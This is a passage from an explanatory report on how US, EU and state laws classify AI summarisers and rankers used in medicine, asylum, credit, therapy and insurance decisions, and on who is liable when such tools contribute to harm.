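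The second change matters less than it seems, because urgent software remains a device. The National Law Review article correctly reports that the FDA removed urgency from the third condition. But software must meet all four conditions, and the FDA still considers a professional facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, as the fourth requires. In several examples, the FDA still cites both the third and fourth conditions when rejecting urgent software, which may explain some of the confusion.

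The third change in the 2026 version dropped the FDA's 2022 claim that professionals were more likely to accept a single output than one from a list. The definition of automation bias, including commission and omission errors, remains. The evidence for the dropped claim was never strong. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, participants followed wrong diagnoses more often when these came first in a list of five than when they saw a single answer. One experiment can't show that lists are worse in general, but it doesn't support a rule that treats them as safer.

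A deeper problem is that the fourth condition requires only that the software let professionals check the evidence. They may still defer to the AI, as in the heart-sound experiment, so a product can fully meet the FDA's test and have considerable effective authority.

The agency is considering a different approach for generative AI, which includes language models. In August the FDA (2026) invited comments on a discussion paper, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes. The approach would rate each function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, with levels for giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. A function that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat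 would rank as less risky than one that starts a clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke.

This resembles Liu and Liu's scale, with possible harm added. A summariser would probably count as non-directive, but a ranker is harder to place because a list that starts with "go to hospital now" directs people more forcefully than a list of creams for a rash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that the line between non-directive and action-directing output "is not self-evident" and asks for worked examples. The Chamber is a business lobby whose members include device makers, but its warning that companies may design products around the category boundaries is plausible. The FDA's discussion paper does not change policy.

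### Preparatory tasks under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can qualify. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in asylum, policing, courts, hiring and public benefits.

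Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, including those that perform only a preparatory task for a later assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to the product route, which most medical devices follow. If a hospital ranker needs an independent assessment as a medical device, its provider therefore can't avoid the rules by calling it preparatory. Emergency patient triage is a partial exception to this division between medical devices and Annex III systems, because it is a medical use listed in Annex III.

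The European Commission interprets "preparatory" narrowly. The task has to come before the assessment and have very little effect on its outcome. Indexing, searching and linking documents can qualify. So can giving an official the legal provisions and internal guidance that apply to a type of benefits claim, because this doesn't evaluate the claim itself. A recommendation about a particular case does not qualify.

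A related exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, and the Commission illustrates it with visa applications. A system may turn scanned documents into text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful, hides any of them or suggests whether the applicant is credible.

On this reading, a ranker that shows an asylum caseworker which decision fits best is plainly high-risk. A summariser like the Home Office's is a closer case, but the stronger argument is that it would also be high-risk in an EU country. The exemption has to be read narrowly and covers only systems that don't materially influence the outcome. A summary of an interview is about one claimant, and deciding which of 50 pages to keep is much like labelling some of them less useful. The summariser's defenders could reply that it recommends nothing and that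 the Act's explanatory text lists "processing" among preparatory tasks. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not govern the Home Office's use of its tool in British asylum claims.

A system that *profiles* people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Scoring applicants' honesty would be profiling, but sorting them by age is not necessarily profiling. A tool that summarises claims could count as profiling if it added even one sentence about how reliable the claimant seems.

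### Does a human in the loop change the risk class?

According to the European Commission, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, and a provider can't lower it "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Commission therefore rejects the argument, often made by developers, that a system is low-risk because a person makes the final decision. The human's role can still be evidence that a task is preparatory. For example, if a caseworker assesses the whole file from scratch, the software may contribute little.

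The Commission also looks at connected systems as a whole. A company can't split a product into a summariser that seems harmless and a ranker that reads the summary, then claim the exemption for the summariser. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

Under these guidelines, human involvement is a duty that comes with high-risk status. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

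- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions for effective control described in the review of AI in nursing. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could warn users about automation bias and add a stop button, and reviewers could still miss most errors. Planting known errors, as a hospital can do, would be a much better test of whether the oversight works.

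None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the product route. The guidelines could also change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union will have final authority over what the Act means.

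### When a score counts as a decision

The same court has already ruled on a closely related question under an older law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person usually also has the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

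SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decided whether to lend.

In December 2023, the court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low. The judges also saw a gap in the woman's protection if only the lender made a decision, because she could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated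 the score.

The ruling treats a score as a decision because of its effective authority, even though the lender has all the formal authority. A ranker could fall under the same rule if its users nearly always choose the first option and the choice seriously affects someone. A summariser fits the rule less well because it produces no score or recommendation. But if officials stopped reading files and decided from summaries alone, a claimant could reasonably argue that the summary had the same determining role, although the court has not ruled on that question.

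It also set no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and that reliance can't be measured only by how often the lender's decisions match the scores. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 95 without seeing the scores, the scores led to only 5 of the refusals. If staff would have refused only 40, the scores led to 55.

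### Therapy in Illinois

Some American states regulate particular professional tasks instead of classifying software. Illinois did this for psychotherapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which distinguishes three kinds of work.

*Administrative support* includes scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements. *Supplementary support* includes keeping records and therapy notes, and finding outside services for a client. A licensed professional may use AI for both but takes full responsibility for what the AI produces. If the AI uses a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first receive a written explanation and give consent.

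Only the professional may provide therapy itself. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. It may produce recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. The law also bars companies from offering AI therapy directly to the public without a licensed professional. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

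An AI tool that drafts therapy notes therefore counts as supplementary support and is legal with the right consent, even though its wording can influence treatment. A tool that ranks cognitive behavioural therapy above medication would need the therapist's approval.

Asynchronous oversight is harder to classify. If a therapist in Illinois approved AI-written feedback before it reached clients, as the psychologist did in the Swedish trial, the therapist could argue that each message was a reviewed recommendation. A regulator could counter that the client was having a therapeutic conversation with a machine, especially if the therapist never edited the messages.

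### Insurance denials in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, applies when an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary. AI may help with the review but may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the relevant field, must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

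An insurer can therefore use a summariser to prepare a claim and a ranker to suggest an answer, but neither may issue the denial. The requirement to consider the patient's history and circumstances is more useful than a requirement to sign, because Cigna's doctors signed their denials far too quickly to have considered a medical history. The law doesn't set a minimum review time, though, so a regulator would have to work out from the insurer's logs whether a real review took place.

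The rule still lets software approve a claim without a physician. This makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The law has a large gap, though, because states generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

| Law | Summariser | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Usually exempt if it works from written records and its basis is open to review | Exempt under the same conditions, but not for urgent decisions |
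| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | Probably high-risk if it condenses an individual case | High-risk |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably not a decision, unless users decide from it alone | A decision if users rely on it heavily and it seriously affects someone |
| Illinois | Allowed for notes, with consent for recorded sessions | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves the recommendation |
| California | Allowed | May advise, but a qualified professional must decide to deny care |

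The FDA and the AI Act classify a product mainly by what its developer intends it to do, which a regulator can assess before anyone uses it. The test in the SCHUFA ruling depends on what users do with the output. This is a closer measure of who really decides, but nobody can apply it until the product is in use. A regulator could combine the two by classifying a product before sale and then checking how often its users depart from its advice.

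### Who is liable when the patient is harmed?

These rules determine what developers and professionals may do. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays, and a defendant who followed the rules can still be held liable.

Physicians owe patients a *duty of care*. A patient who sues for negligence normally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. Using AI does not remove that duty. Suppose the summary of the 58-year-old man's file omits his father's torn aorta and the physician gives him a blood thinner. A court would ask whether a competent physician would have asked about the family history or opened the record. It helps the physician if most colleagues rely on the same summaries, but a court can still find a common practice careless.

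With a ranker, liability depends on whether following or rejecting its advice was reasonable. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through the possible cases under American law. A physician who gives standard care is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. One who follows an AI away from standard care and harms the patient risks liability. The safest course for physicians is therefore to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do, which gives up much of the benefit of a system that is sometimes better than standard practice. This could change if using AI becomes standard care, because ignoring it might then be negligent.

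The hospital can be liable too, both for its employees' negligence and for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining a system. The outcome of suing the developer is harder to predict in the United States, where product liability is mostly state law and courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is a good argument for testing by developers, though the groups' members would benefit from the change. The FDA also does not decide malpractice cases, so a physician could still be sued for using a well-tested product carelessly.

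### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law will soon make claims against developers easier. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

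A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output doesn't necessarily make a product defective. No summariser includes everything, and even a good ranker might be wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A patient would have a stronger case if the summariser regularly left out allergies, or if the developer had advertised its summaries as complete.

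Patients rarely have access to the evidence for such a claim, so the directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose it. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects from updates under their control. They can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

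The directive also lets a patient recover full compensation from the developer when a defective ranker and a careless physician both contributed to an injury. The developer may then try to recover a share from the physician or hospital under national law.

The protection is much weaker outside medicine. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover the wrongful refusal of an asylum claim or loan in itself, so people who are refused have to rely on appeals, privacy law or claims against the authority. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

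### How jurors judge physicians who use AI

American juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people apply these standards. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI advised a physician on treatment and the patient was then harmed. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or non-standard care, and whether the physician followed it.

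Participants judged physicians more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI. Accepting the AI's advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of being held liable, but rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care did not similarly reduce it. Participants were more lenient towards physicians who follow AI than Price and colleagues' legal analysis would suggest. Their judgements also give physicians a reason to accept advice they doubt.

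Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In the brain bleed case, about 56 per cent sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved. The figure was about 73 per cent when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50 per cent, and the difference from having no AI could be due to chance. The lung cancer case showed a similar pattern.

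An AI's disagreement can therefore hurt a physician in court more than its agreement can help. This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has more reason to look again. But the jurors knew that the warning was right, while the radiologist had to judge it among many false alarms. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong generally made them more lenient, so lawyers who defend physicians have good reason to present a system's error rates.

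In both experiments, people read short descriptions online and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. The results are therefore better evidence of which way people lean than of how often physicians would lose in court. They also apply more to rankers than to summarisers, since a rejected recommendation is easy to describe to a jury. If a summary left something out, a lawyer would more likely show the jury the missing fact in the original record and ask why the physician had not read it.

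### Does the nearest human take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this concern a name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a technological failure they had little control over, protecting the reputation of the system and its makers. She draws on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the designs that had made those mistakes likely.

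In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she had some control over the outcome. They also criticised Uber's safety practices and its poor supervision of drivers, who could easily lose attention while watching a car that rarely needed their help. The case fits the first half of Elish's claim, that the nearest human takes the blame, better than the second, that the failure was beyond that person's control.

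Experiments also give the first half some support. Awad and colleagues (2020) reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* that people blamed the machine less when a human shared control and both had erred. The radiologist study fits this, because the AI's missing the same bleed did little to reduce the blame on the radiologist.

But people do not always blame the nearest human. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked away from the road, and ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. The insurance lawsuits are a better comparison for professional work. Patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, the companies behind the systems, instead of the doctors who had signed the denials. A company has more money than an employee, and in the Cigna case internal documents had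 shown how the system worked. If nobody outside a hospital can see such documents, the physician's name on the order may be the only lead.

No experiment described here tests the second half directly, since the radiologists in the vignettes could have looked at the scans more carefully. Researchers could give mock jurors two versions of the same missed diagnosis that differ only in whether the physician had ten minutes and the full record or 20 seconds and a summary. If jurors blamed both physicians equally, Elish would be right in the strong sense. If they shifted the blame to the hospital in the second version, it would be very important for courts to learn how the work was organised.

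Laws can shift liability toward the professional or toward the developer. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for AI output, and California requires a qualified professional to make each denial. Neither law requires employers to allow a minimum time for review, so a professional with an impossible workload could be liable for errors they had no real chance to catch. When a defective product injures a patient, the EU directive prevents the developer from using the professional's mistake to reduce the patient's compensation.
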